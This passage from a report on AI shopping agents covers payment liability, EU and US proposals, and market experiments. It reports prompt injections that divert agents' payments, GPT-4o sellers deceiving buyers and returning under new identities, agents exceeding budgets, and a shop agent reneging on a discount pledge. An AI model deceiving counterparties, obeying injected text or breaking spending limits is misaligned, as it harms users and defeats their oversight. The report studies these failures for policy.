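The European Law Institute, an association of legal scholars and practitioners, has drafted a rule that avoids this problem. It would forbid businesses from designing an online interface in a way likely to impair a digital assistant's ability to perform its functions. The drafters adapted it from an EU ban on manipulative website design that protects people's ability to make "free and informed decisions", but left out those words. Their version would cover the hidden text without requiring anyone to decide whether software can be deceived, and it protects the agent only as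 a tool the customer relies on.

The agent's provider can also mislead the customer. In Britain, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 defines a commercial practice broadly enough to include how a provider designs and runs its agent, according to CMS. If the agent describes a £260 inkjet as a £200 laser printer, and the customer approves the purchase because of this, the provider may have broken the law even though the shop described the printer correctly. Hiding that a seller paid for the recommendation could also be misleading. If the agent presents a product with its price but omits required information such as the seller's identity, the provider may break the law even if nobody is harmed.

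These rules are harder to apply if the agent buys the printer without asking the customer. The provider has then told the customer nothing about the printer, and the customer has not chosen that particular product. CMS suggests that it might be acceptable for the shop to give the required information only to the agent.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance on 9 March 2026. According to the law firm TLT, the CMA's position is that the same consumer law applies whether customers deal with a person or an AI agent, and that businesses are responsible for what their agents say and do. HSF Kramer (2026), another law firm, adds that businesses should train agents to respect customers' statutory rights, test them and keep checking how they perform. The CMA can fine firms that break the law, as Lewis Silkin (2026) warns its clients, but a fine does not refund the customer.

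### Disputing the payment

The customer could instead tell their bank that they never authorised the purchase. Sheppard Mullin's *When AI Clicks "Pay"* predicts more disputes in which the customer considers an agent's purchase unauthorised but the bank and the shop consider it valid.

For American debit cards and bank transfers, a payment is unauthorised if someone other than the customer initiated it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it. Under the official interpretation, a customer who gives their card to a relative or co-worker is liable for everything that person spends, even beyond what the customer allowed, until the customer tells the bank that the person may no longer use the card.

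Chargeflow found no guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the responsible regulator, on whether an AI agent counts as such a person. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), which represents American banks, also says it is uncertain how the law applies to these payments. The answer matters less in the case of the printer, because the customer is likely to lose under most interpretations.

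| How a court might treat the agent | Is the $260 debit payment unauthorised? | Most the customer can lose |
|---|---|---|
| As a tool the customer used to pay | No | $260 |
| As a person the customer gave the card to | No, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop | $260 |
| As someone else acting without authority | Yes, but only if the customer got no benefit | $50, if reported within two business days |

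Even under the last interpretation, the bank could object that the customer has a working printer. Paying by credit card wouldn't clearly help, because the test for credit cards also accepts "apparent authority", meaning authority that the shop could reasonably infer from the customer's behaviour. A customer who gives an agent their card details makes the agent look authorised.

A hijacked agent is a harder case. Suppose a prompt injection makes an agent send $5,000 to a thief. American law limits the customer's loss if a thief steals their password, but not if a thief tricks them into paying. Here the thief tricked the customer's software, so neither rule clearly applies. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, has asked the regulator to make sure customers who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors corrected.

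In Britain, a payment is authorised if the payer consented in the way agreed with their payment firm, and someone else may initiate it for them. It is unclear whether a particular purchase by an agent falls within that consent. A customer who had agreed with the bank that the agent could spend up to £200 would have a stronger case for disputing a larger purchase than one who had only typed the limit into a chat. The Treasury consulted on changing these rules until 6 October 2026 and had not responded by mid-November.

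Card networks have moved faster than legislators. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released a framework for payments by AI agents on 18 April. According to Chargeflow, the edition of Visa's rules dated 24 October 2026 requires platforms to get the cardholder's consent before an agent stores card details or acts on payment instructions. Each instruction must have an expiry date, the agent may use only criteria the cardholder set, and an order confirmation must remain available for at least 120 days. Another clause makes the cardholder responsible for anything the agent's payment provider does.

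If the customer set the $200 limit through such a platform, the $260 purchase appears to break the rule on criteria, but the cardholder is still responsible for it. Visa can protect future customers by disqualifying the provider, but that doesn't compensate the cardholder. The rules don't add a procedure for disputes about agents. They govern the financial institutions in Visa's network, so they can't take away a cardholder's rights under federal law. But those rights depend on whether the payment was authorised, and a bank could cite the clause as evidence that it was.

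### Claiming from the agent's provider

The provider seems the obvious one to blame, because its agent ignored a clear limit. Many providers try to avoid this responsibility in their terms of service. According to CMS, a term that excluded all of a provider's liability would be unfair and unenforceable in Britain. American courts can refuse to enforce a grossly one-sided term, but customers would have to persuade them case by case.

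Busch finds that EU consumer law gives little specific guidance on how to divide a loss from an AI agent's purchase between the customer, the provider and the seller. Product liability law won't help much either, because the EU's new directive covers software but compensates people for injuries and for damaged property or data, not for a bad bargain.

Customers may also struggle to prove their case, because they have to show what they asked for and what the agent did, and the provider usually holds the logs. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that logs could help companies prove that a user had authorised an agent. Logs could also prove that the agent ignored a limit, but few people would sue over a purchase as small as a printer to find out. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in September 2026 that it was too early for new laws on AI agents, but he warned companies not to use agents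 to shield themselves from blame.

### Two cases of mistaken and tricked software

Courts have dealt with expensive mistakes by trading software before. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a dispute over trades made in April 2017, after a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine left few offers on its market. Quoine's software closed the positions of two customers who had traded with borrowed money, buying ether at whatever price was available. The trading firm B2C2 had programmed its software to offer ether at 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the usual price, when it lacked market data. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

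Under the law of mistake, Quoine needed to show that B2C2 knew about the buyers' error or had unfairly taken advantage of it. Because the programs could not know anything, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the software. They found that he had not set the price knowing that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, and B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract. One judge dissented. He would have asked what an honest trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

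The majority's test suits programs that follow fixed rules, but it's harder to apply to an AI agent that sets prices in ways its developer never wrote down. Suppose a seller's AI agent charges the customer's agent €26,000 for the printer. A court looking for the programmer's knowledge might find that nobody had thought about printers, while a court using the dissenting judge's approach would immediately recognize the error. A consumer in Europe could also cancel within 14 days, a right that the traders on Quoine's exchange did not have.

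In May 2024, American prosecutors charged the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno with wire fraud and other crimes for allegedly tricking trading bots on Ethereum, a public blockchain, and taking about $25 million from the bots' operators in 12 seconds. The bots looked for pending purchases that would raise a token's price, bought the token just beforehand and sold it just afterwards. According to the indictment, the brothers used purchases of rarely traded tokens as bait, then used a false digital signature to see the bots' orders early and rearrange them, which left the bots with practically worthless tokens.

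The defence argued that the brothers had outwitted traders whose own strategy was predatory. The jury could not agree, so the judge declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025. Prosecutors then sought a retrial. The mistrial set no precedent on when tricking software amounts to fraud.

In both cases the claims and losses belonged to people and companies, and the courts treated the software as their tool. Neither case involved incoherent preferences. The bots, for example, lost money because they relied on a false assumption about the order in which their trades would execute.

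### The EU's proposed rules

On 11 November 2026, the EU's executive proposed a law that deals directly with AI agents. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Chargeflow reports that Article 26 would require traders that offer purchasing agents to give consumers a choice of three settings:

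- The agent asks before every purchase.
- The agent asks before purchases that meet criteria the consumer sets, such as a price above €200.
- The agent buys without asking, within the consumer's instructions.

Under the second setting, with a threshold of €200, the agent would have had to ask before it spent €260 on the printer. Under every setting, the consumer would keep their existing rights, including the right to cancel. If the provider is paid for proposing a purchase or has another conflict of interest involving the seller, it would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, even under the third setting.

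Article 26 excludes financial services, where a bad purchase can cost far more than a printer. It also leaves the validity of contracts made by agents to national law, although Busch had wanted policymakers to settle that question first. He recommends building information duties, consent and redress into the protocols that agents use, so that the protocols would enforce much of the law automatically.

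The proposal also has a general ban on deceptive design, which covers interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their behaviour (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Whether the ban covers text that only an agent can read would depend on the same argument as before. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) leave open whether the proposal would protect consumers well when AI agents are involved.

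Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. The three settings arguably do this too, since a consumer who chooses to confirm everything may soon approve purchases without reading them, and one who confirms nothing has to notice mistakes later. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after the law takes effect. The maximum fine would be 6% of worldwide turnover.

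### Duties of loyalty for providers

Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. Suppose the shop charging €260 for the printer pays the agent's provider a 10% commission, and the shop charging €180 pays 2%. The provider earns €26 from the worse purchase and €3.60 from the better one. Under the EU proposal, it could recommend the worse one if it disclosed the commission and the customer agreed. A fiduciary duty like the one some financial advisers owe would require it to recommend the better one.

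Busch suggests that providers may need obligations of "loyalty by design", along with rules on disclosing commercial relationships. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner published a draft bill in June 2026 that would create a federal registry of trusted AI agents and ensure that agents operate like fiduciaries, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*.

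In The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, the law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher worry that large retail platforms will control the leading agents and steer purchases toward their own products, and that customers will find a biased algorithm harder to detect than a biased salesperson. They want standard labels, checked by outside auditors, that show which sources an agent consults and whether it favours particular sellers. They also want customers to be able to move their preferences and history to a rival agent, and to switch any agent off for shopping decisions with personal or political meaning, such as gifts and boycotts.

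They also fear that an agent trained on a person's past purchases will keep buying what that person used to want. This is a drawback of making choices more consistent, because an agent that stops its owner from contradicting last year's preferences may also stop them from acting on a change of mind.

A duty of loyalty alone wouldn't have prevented the original mistake with the printer, because the agent misread the page and had no conflict of interest. Preventing it would require a duty of care, and courts would have to decide how often a competent AI agent may be wrong. A duty of loyalty also wouldn't settle what a provider should do for a customer whose preferences are circular. The provider, like the job candidate's lawyer, would have to choose which preference to override.

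### Rights for AI systems themselves

These proposals would all protect the people who use agents. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving advanced AI systems with goals of their own the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who wrong them.

Their argument is about preventing conflict between humans and such systems. They compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, though both would be better off at peace. A bare promise of peace doesn't help, because neither side can trust the other to keep it. Enforceable contracts let the two sides make many small trades, and whichever side attacks gives up the profit from all future trades. An eBay seller deciding whether to cheat similarly weighs a one-time gain against future sales.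 The AI system also needs property rights, because otherwise it couldn't keep what it earned.

With these rights, an AI system could lose its own money and so have a retained loss in the same sense as a person. It could also ask a court to undo a contract because of fraud or mistake. But the system might have too little money to compensate a customer it harmed, so the law would still have to decide when its developer or deployer was responsible.

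Giving an AI system the right to make contracts would not also give it consumer protection. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive defines a consumer as a natural person (a human being), so an AI system that bought something for itself would have no cooling-off period. If it had the job candidate's circular preferences, it could make a valid contract with the dean for each swap, pay $60 and have no right to a refund.

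## Experiments with AI agents in markets with and without protections

Researchers have begun to measure how much AI agents lose in markets with different protections. Most of these markets are simulations in which language models play both buyers and sellers, though Anthropic has also let its Claude models trade real goods. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

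In the simulations, an agent may see a record of its past trades and change its tactics. But nobody retrains a model because it was cheated, and a losing agent doesn't run out of money and leave. So the simulations measure losses but can't show whether losses would drive incoherent agents out of a market. Most of the losses also come from misjudging the other party, a mistake that agents with coherent preferences can make too.

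### A market for repairs

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) studied credence goods, which are services such as repairs where the buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether the work was needed or done well. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played four experts and four consumers. Each consumer had a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the experts could tell which.

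A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both small and large ones. A solved problem is worth 10 to the consumer, who pays even if the treatment fails. The experts post a price for each treatment. Each consumer then either picks an expert or stays out of the market and receives 1.6.

With no rule, an expert earns the most by giving everyone the cheap treatment and charging for the expensive one. If the high price is p, the consumer expects

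0.5 × (10 − p) + 0.5 × (−p) = 5 − p

At a price of 3, the consumer expects a payoff of 2, which is better than staying out. At a price of 4, they expect only 1. Competition should therefore push the high price down to 3, which leaves the expert a profit of 1.

Under the second rule, consumers can verify which treatment they received, so the expert must charge the price posted for it. The expert can still choose the wrong treatment, and will prefer whichever has the larger profit margin. Prices of 3 and 7 give both treatments a margin of 1, so the expert has no reason to cheat, and the consumer's expected payoff is 5, which is 10 minus the average price of 5.

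Under liability, the expert must solve the problem. Experts can still charge the high price, p, for a cheap treatment, so a consumer expects to pay p and gain 10 − p. At a price of 5, the consumer gains 5 and the expert makes an average of 1, since treatments cost 4 on average.

### One round of trading

Erlei and Meub ran 50 single-round markets for each combination of rule and instruction. They gave some experts no goal and told others to maximise their own payoff. The table compares the prices the experts set with what a consumer could expect from an expert who follows the incentives and is honest if both treatments are equally profitable.

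| Rule | Experts' goal | Average prices (cheap, expensive) | Consumer's expected payoff | Consumers who traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Not specified | 5, 8 | −3 | None |
| No rule | Own payoff | 5, 7 | −2 | None |
| Verifiable treatment | Not specified | 4, 7 | 1 | All |
| Verifiable treatment | Own payoff | 5, 9 | 3 | None |
| Liability | Either | 8, 8 | 2 | All |

With no rule, the consumers were right to stay out. With verifiable treatment, they accepted prices of 4 and 7, even though these make the cheap treatment more profitable for the expert and leave the consumer with less than the 1.6 from staying out. They refused prices of 5 and 9, even though these give the expert no reason to cheat. Their distrust was justified, because cheating was widespread among these experts anyway.

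Liability brought every consumer into the market. It also made their decision simpler, since they only had to subtract the price from 10 and didn't need to predict what the expert would do. But at a price of 8, consumers gained only 0.4 more than they would have by staying out, while experts could make 4 per trade. The rule was also perfectly enforced, whereas real customers often have to prove that a repair was bad, which is hard when they can't judge it.

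Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, had used the same single-round market and found that AI agents made no successful trades when there was no liability. Markets of people were much more efficient because the experts were more considerate and the consumers more trusting.

Erlei also tested a protection that is available only when software makes the decisions, which is to show consumers the software's goal. Human experts could delegate their choices to a language model and pick its goal. When consumers could see the goal, experts who had told the model to maximise the combined payoff took business from experts who used self-interested models and from those who decided for themselves. These markets were very efficient even with no other rule. The gain disappeared when consumers couldn't see the goals.

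### Sixteen rounds of trading

Erlei and Meub then let the same eight agents trade for 16 rounds, in 15 markets per combination. In half of the markets, consumers could recognise experts they had dealt with before. This is weaker than eBay's reputation system, because consumers couldn't see how an expert had treated anyone else. The researchers didn't test liability over 16 rounds, because it had already solved the problem in one round. The study therefore can't show whether competition would eventually have lowered the liable experts' high prices.

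Prices fell over the first few rounds and most consumers began to trade, but cheating continued. The next table compares GPT-5.1 experts that had no set goal with people in a 2011 experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, which used almost the same set-up. The payoffs are calculated from the reported cheating rates and prices, assuming that half of all problems are big.

| Rule | Big problems left unsolved: people | Big problems left unsolved: GPT-5.1 | Consumer's expected payoff per trade: people | Consumer's expected payoff per trade: GPT-5.1 |
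|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 73% | 100% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Reputation | 64% | 87% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Verifiable treatment | 53% | 100% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Both | 36% | 99% | 2.6 | 2.1 |

Reputation made these GPT-5.1 experts slightly more honest. It made no difference to experts told to maximise their own payoff, who left at least 97% of big problems unsolved under every rule. Verifiable treatment reduced cheating among people but not among AI agents. It still helped the AI consumers, because experts could no longer charge the high price for the cheap treatment, and the average price paid fell from 4.7 to 2.7. Without verifiable treatment, the consumers kept trading when they could have expected a higher payoff from staying out. Erlei and Meub concluded that the consumers focused on low prices and did not infer the experts' incentives from the margins.

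Reputation seems to have had larger effects on the agents' total earnings, but the direction depended on the experts' goal. When experts maximised their own payoff, the four consumers together earned $160 over 16 rounds without reputation and $55 with it. They would have earned $102 by staying out of the market. When experts had no set goal, reputation raised consumers' earnings from $103 to $184.

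Much of this difference is probably luck. If experts always give the cheap treatment, consumers earn more when more of their problems are small. In the markets with self-interested experts, the reported averages imply that about 69% of problems were small without reputation and about 47% with it. With an even split, consumers would have earned roughly $79 without reputation and $67 with it. These earnings are therefore weak evidence that reputation harms AI agents.

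The experts' instructions mattered more than reputation. Experts told to care only about fairness between themselves and the consumer left at most 5% of big problems unsolved. Experts told to maximise the combined payoff were also mostly honest, but when there was no rule on treatments, they charged so little that they lost about $60 per market. A firm that deployed such an agent would have to subsidise it or change its instructions.

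Whether fairness was profitable depended on the market's protections. Without reputation or verifiable treatment, fair experts broke even, while experts with no set goal made about 2 per round. With both, fair experts made 1.15 and experts with no set goal made 0.87. This suggests that such protections could change which sellers survive. But all the experts in a market had the same instructions, so the experiment didn't test whether fair ones would take customers from dishonest ones.

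### Ratings and deposits

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, May 2026) reports tests of public ratings in a market where OpenAI's GPT-4o played ten sellers and ten buyers for ten rounds. A high-quality product cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality one cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4. A seller who passed off a low-quality product as high-quality made $6, compared with $4 from an honest high-quality sale, and the buyer lost $4.

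Every round, the researchers asked each seller about five known weaknesses of reputation systems.

| Weakness | What the seller said it would do | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bad ratings don't matter after the last sale | Sell low quality in a final round | 100% |
| Sellers can change names | Return under a new identity to clear bad ratings | 63% |
| New sellers have no record | Sell low quality while buyers know nothing | 43% |
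| Sellers can build up a good record in order to exploit it | Cut prices to gain a high rating quickly | 23% |
| Ratings appear after a delay | Act dishonestly before the ratings appear | 16% |

These are answers to hypothetical questions, and some overstate dishonesty. Selling low-quality goods is honest if the seller labels them correctly, and honest shops also cut prices to win their first customers. In the actual trading, about 46 of 357 sales per run (13%) were deceptive, and sellers returned under a new identity about 11 times per run.

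Ratings could do little in this market because buyers bought everything on offer. A bad rating therefore didn't reduce a seller's sales, whereas eBay sellers with bad ratings do lose business. GPT-4o was more honest than a seller who cared only about profit, who would have cheated every time.

The researchers then added what they call warrants. A seller can back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit. The buyer can pay $1 to challenge the claim, and receives the deposit if the claim was false. A seller who cheats earns $6 if unchallenged, but loses $2 overall if caught. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, cheating earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from honesty when p is above 1/4.

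With warrants, deceptive sales fell from 46 to 14 per run. Sellers' total profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625, and buyers' total gain rose from $776 to $1,485. Both increased mainly because sellers offered more high-quality goods. The reported profits equal the margins on the goods sold, with nothing subtracted for lost deposits. Unless the totals exclude lost deposits, the deposits must have worked by deterring deception rather than by compensating buyers.

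Warrants deterred deception less when sellers read a message about competitors cutting their prices. Deceptive sales then averaged 9.8 per run with ratings alone and 8.0 with warrants. When the message was about higher platform fees, warrants reduced the average from 7.4 to zero, and when it was about an urgent debt, from 9.6 to 1.0. Each test had only five runs, and the results varied a lot between runs.

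### Manipulation and first offers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, October 2025), a Microsoft-led study, tested shopping agents in a simulated market without ratings or refunds. Each agent had to find a restaurant or building contractor that met a customer's needs at the lowest price.

Some businesses in the market tried to manipulate the agents. Their tactics included false credentials, invented popularity, frightening claims about rivals and prompt injections. The models differed widely:

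- Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost everything.
- GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most tactics, though strong prompt injections sometimes worked on Gemini.
- GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, sent money to manipulative businesses. Prompt injections often captured all of their payments, and the two smaller models were also easily swayed by false credentials and invented popularity.

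Even models that resisted manipulation didn't shop carefully. Every model accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one of the strongest biases toward the first offer, and in some tests always accepted it.

An agent that always accepts the first offer loses nothing when the offers are equally good. When they differ, it buys A if A arrives first and B if B does, so its choices don't follow any fixed ranking of the two. A business can then win customers by replying faster instead of charging less. The habit also weakens the protection that competition gives inconsistent buyers, because rivals can't undercut an offer the agent has already accepted.

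In the restaurant market, raising the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

### Bargaining and budgets

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine models bargained with one another over real products such as electronics, cars and homes. The buyer's agent knew the retail price and had a budget it was not allowed to exceed. The seller's agent also knew the wholesale price and was not allowed to sell below it.

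The weakest models broke these limits most often. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.5% for DeepSeek-V3. Qwen2.5-7B also sold below the wholesale price in 7.9% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 5.8%.

Buyers also bargained less when they had more to spend, getting an average discount almost nine percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest. Part of this gap may arise because a buyer with a small budget can complete a purchase only at a large discount. But some agents with large budgets paid more than the retail price, often after the seller asked for their budget and they revealed it. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 avoided this mistake.

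Suppose an agent has a limit of $1,200 and instructions to buy a $1,000 laptop as cheaply as possible. If it tells the seller its limit and agrees to pay $1,100, it has wasted at least $100. A payment system that blocks anything above $1,200 would stop an agent that tried to pay $1,300, but it would not prevent this loss. Spending limits therefore protect users better from agents that disobey instructions than from agents that bargain poorly.

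When one user's agent is weaker than the other's, money shifts from that user to the other. A weaker model paid 1% to 2% more when buying from DeepSeek-R1 than DeepSeek-R1 paid when buying from itself, and it received 7% to 14% less when selling to DeepSeek-R1.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found a similar gap with real belongings. In December 2025, agents traded on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees, who could not intervene once bargaining began. The company ran four versions of the market and carried out the trades from one, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the other versions, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

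On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect.

The employees didn't notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

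Like Gustafsson's job candidate, who was happy with every swap, people who don't notice a bad deal won't complain about it. They also have no reason to replace the agent, so their loss creates little pressure to improve it.

### An AI-run shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) let Claude models run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, with help from Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI systems. In the first phase, in early 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees.

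The shop lost money. According to Anthropic, the model sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts and gave some items away. It also did not accept an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. An employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its staff discount. The model agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

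A refund would have reversed some of these sales, but the staff who bought the cubes had deceived nobody. Consumer law also mainly protects buyers, and here the exploited agent was the seller. Anthropic instead tried to prevent the losses. In the second phase, it used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 and made several other changes:

- Before quoting a price or delivery time, the model had to check both with its research tools.
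- The inventory system always showed what the shop had paid for each item.
- The model could collect payment before ordering a product.
- A second AI agent acted as chief executive, setting targets and reviewing financial decisions.

Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic considered the required checks one of the most effective changes, although they led to higher prices and longer waits. However, the test had no comparison group. The models and instructions had also improved, and the employees had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

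The AI chief executive was less useful. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credit doubled. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic pointed out that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of the same weaknesses, like the Canadian financial advisers who made the same mistakes as their clients.

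Customers could still mislead the agents in ways the checks didn't cover. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to accept until a colleague told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Another persuaded the shopkeeper, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for the name he wanted for the chief executive.

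Anthropic, which had developed and deployed the agent, bore the shop's losses. After the first phase, it changed the model, the instructions and the tools rather than waiting for the agent to learn from those losses. Yudkowsky expected programmers to make this kind of correction if they saw their AI wasting money on taxis.

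## What still pushes AI agents toward coherence when losses are absorbed

When Claude lost money running a shop, Anthropic could act on the loss because it both paid the bills and controlled the model. Most losses from AI agents will fall on someone with less control over the model.

Selection acts on AI models in two stages. A developer trains and tests many versions, releases a few and later retires them. Deployers then choose among the released models and can switch to a rival. The market selection theorems describe a different process, in which bad traders lose influence as they lose wealth. A model has no wealth to lose, so if a shopping agent overpays today, the copy that handles tomorrow's purchase will have the same faults and more of someone else's money to spend. The loss makes agents more coherent only if it reaches someone who can change or replace the model and who can tell that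 the model was at fault.

Copying also makes each fault more valuable to an exploiter. To pump money out of a person, an exploiter has to learn that person's preferences. With a commercial AI agent, they can subscribe, test offers on their own copy in private, and then make the offers that work to other customers' copies. Customers give their agents different instructions, but every copy shares the faults of the underlying model.

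### Where the loss lands

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault in an agent costs each of its million users $10 a year. Removing the fault would take extra computing that costs the developer $2 million a year. A developer that cares only about profit will remove it if

F < rL + nm

where F is the cost of removing the fault, L is the total loss, r is the share of the loss that the developer has to pay, n is the number of users who leave because of the fault, and m is the yearly profit on each of them.

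If users bear the loss, few will notice a missing $10. Suppose 1% notice and leave, and each had brought in $50 a year. The developer then loses $500,000, which is less than a fix would cost. If a payment firm refunds the users, even that 1% have no reason to leave, and the fault costs the developer nothing. If the developer has to cover the losses, the fault costs it $10 million, so it will pay for the fix. It would do so even if it had to cover only a little over a fifth of the losses.

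| Who bears the $10 million | Developer's yearly cost of keeping the fault | Agents this rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Users | $0.5 million | Agents that keep users satisfied, including users who don't notice their losses |
| Payment firm | $0, unless the firm passes the cost on | Agents whose payments rarely lead to a refund |
| Developer | $10 million | Agents that lose less, or that refuse risky purchases |

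The payment firm can't retrain the model, but it has $10 million at stake and sees many users' payments. It can block the agent, require users to confirm its payments, or charge the developer for refunds. British banks responded similarly when they had to refund scam victims, by monitoring payments more closely. If the firm charges the developer, the loss falls on the one company that can fix the model.

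Even a developer that pays for all of its agent's losses may not make the agent's preferences more consistent, because a spending limit or a confirmation screen might prevent most of those losses for less than $2 million.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had both developed and deployed the trading software that nearly ruined it in 2012. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges, and a technician missed one. That server still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A later change had disconnected the counter that stopped the function once it had filled an order. On the morning of 1 August, the signal meant to activate the new code switched on the old function, which kept sending orders.

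In 45 minutes, Knight's software turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

Stock exchanges can cancel trades made at clearly erroneous prices. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, when many share prices briefly collapsed, the exchanges and the SEC replaced much of the case-by-case judgement with fixed thresholds. When an error affected 20 or more stocks, exchanges cancelled only trades at least 30% away from a reference price. After Knight's error, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in six stocks. Knight's total loss was about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, so most of its bad trades were probably well inside the limit. According to press reports, Knight asked for more cancellations and the SEC's chairman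 refused.

Cancelling all the trades would have moved the loss to the traders on the other side, who had done nothing wrong and may already have made further trades that depended on these. Instead, Knight's owners bore the loss, and within a week they had to give up most of the company to investors for $400 million. It merged with a competitor the next year. The SEC also fined the firm $12 million.

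This loss put about as much pressure on Knight as a loss can put on a firm, and the remedy was better controls. The SEC criticised Knight for not having a second technician check the installation and for lacking adequate limits on its orders. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but the firm hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The software had no preferences to make consistent. To avoid a repeat, a firm would need a limit on its total orders and a reliable way to switch the software off.

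### Proposals to make developers pay

Knight's case was simple because one firm wrote the software, ran it and owned the money. With AI agents, the developer, the operator and the owner of the money are often three different parties. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that American law has few precedents on who pays when an agent causes damage, partly because both the developer and the user shape what it does. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may not be strong enough.

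The European Union has a similar gap. It withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for a law after recent incidents involving AI agents.

Members of the US Congress have put forward several proposals:

- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).
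- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call its liability provisions ambitious but note that most of the bill would take 18 months to come into effect.

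The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also want civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senators who favour liability for rogue hacking argue that it would give companies more incentive to prevent harm (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

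That incentive would probably do little for coherence, because these proposals mainly concern damage to strangers. If an agent overpays for its own user's printer, the user probably isn't a third party, so the developer would owe nothing. But if the agent breaks into a shop's computer to get a discount, the shop could sue. Such liability rewards developers whose agents don't harm third parties. If it works, fewer agents will exploit others, so incoherent agents will be safer.

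### Waste that nobody refunds

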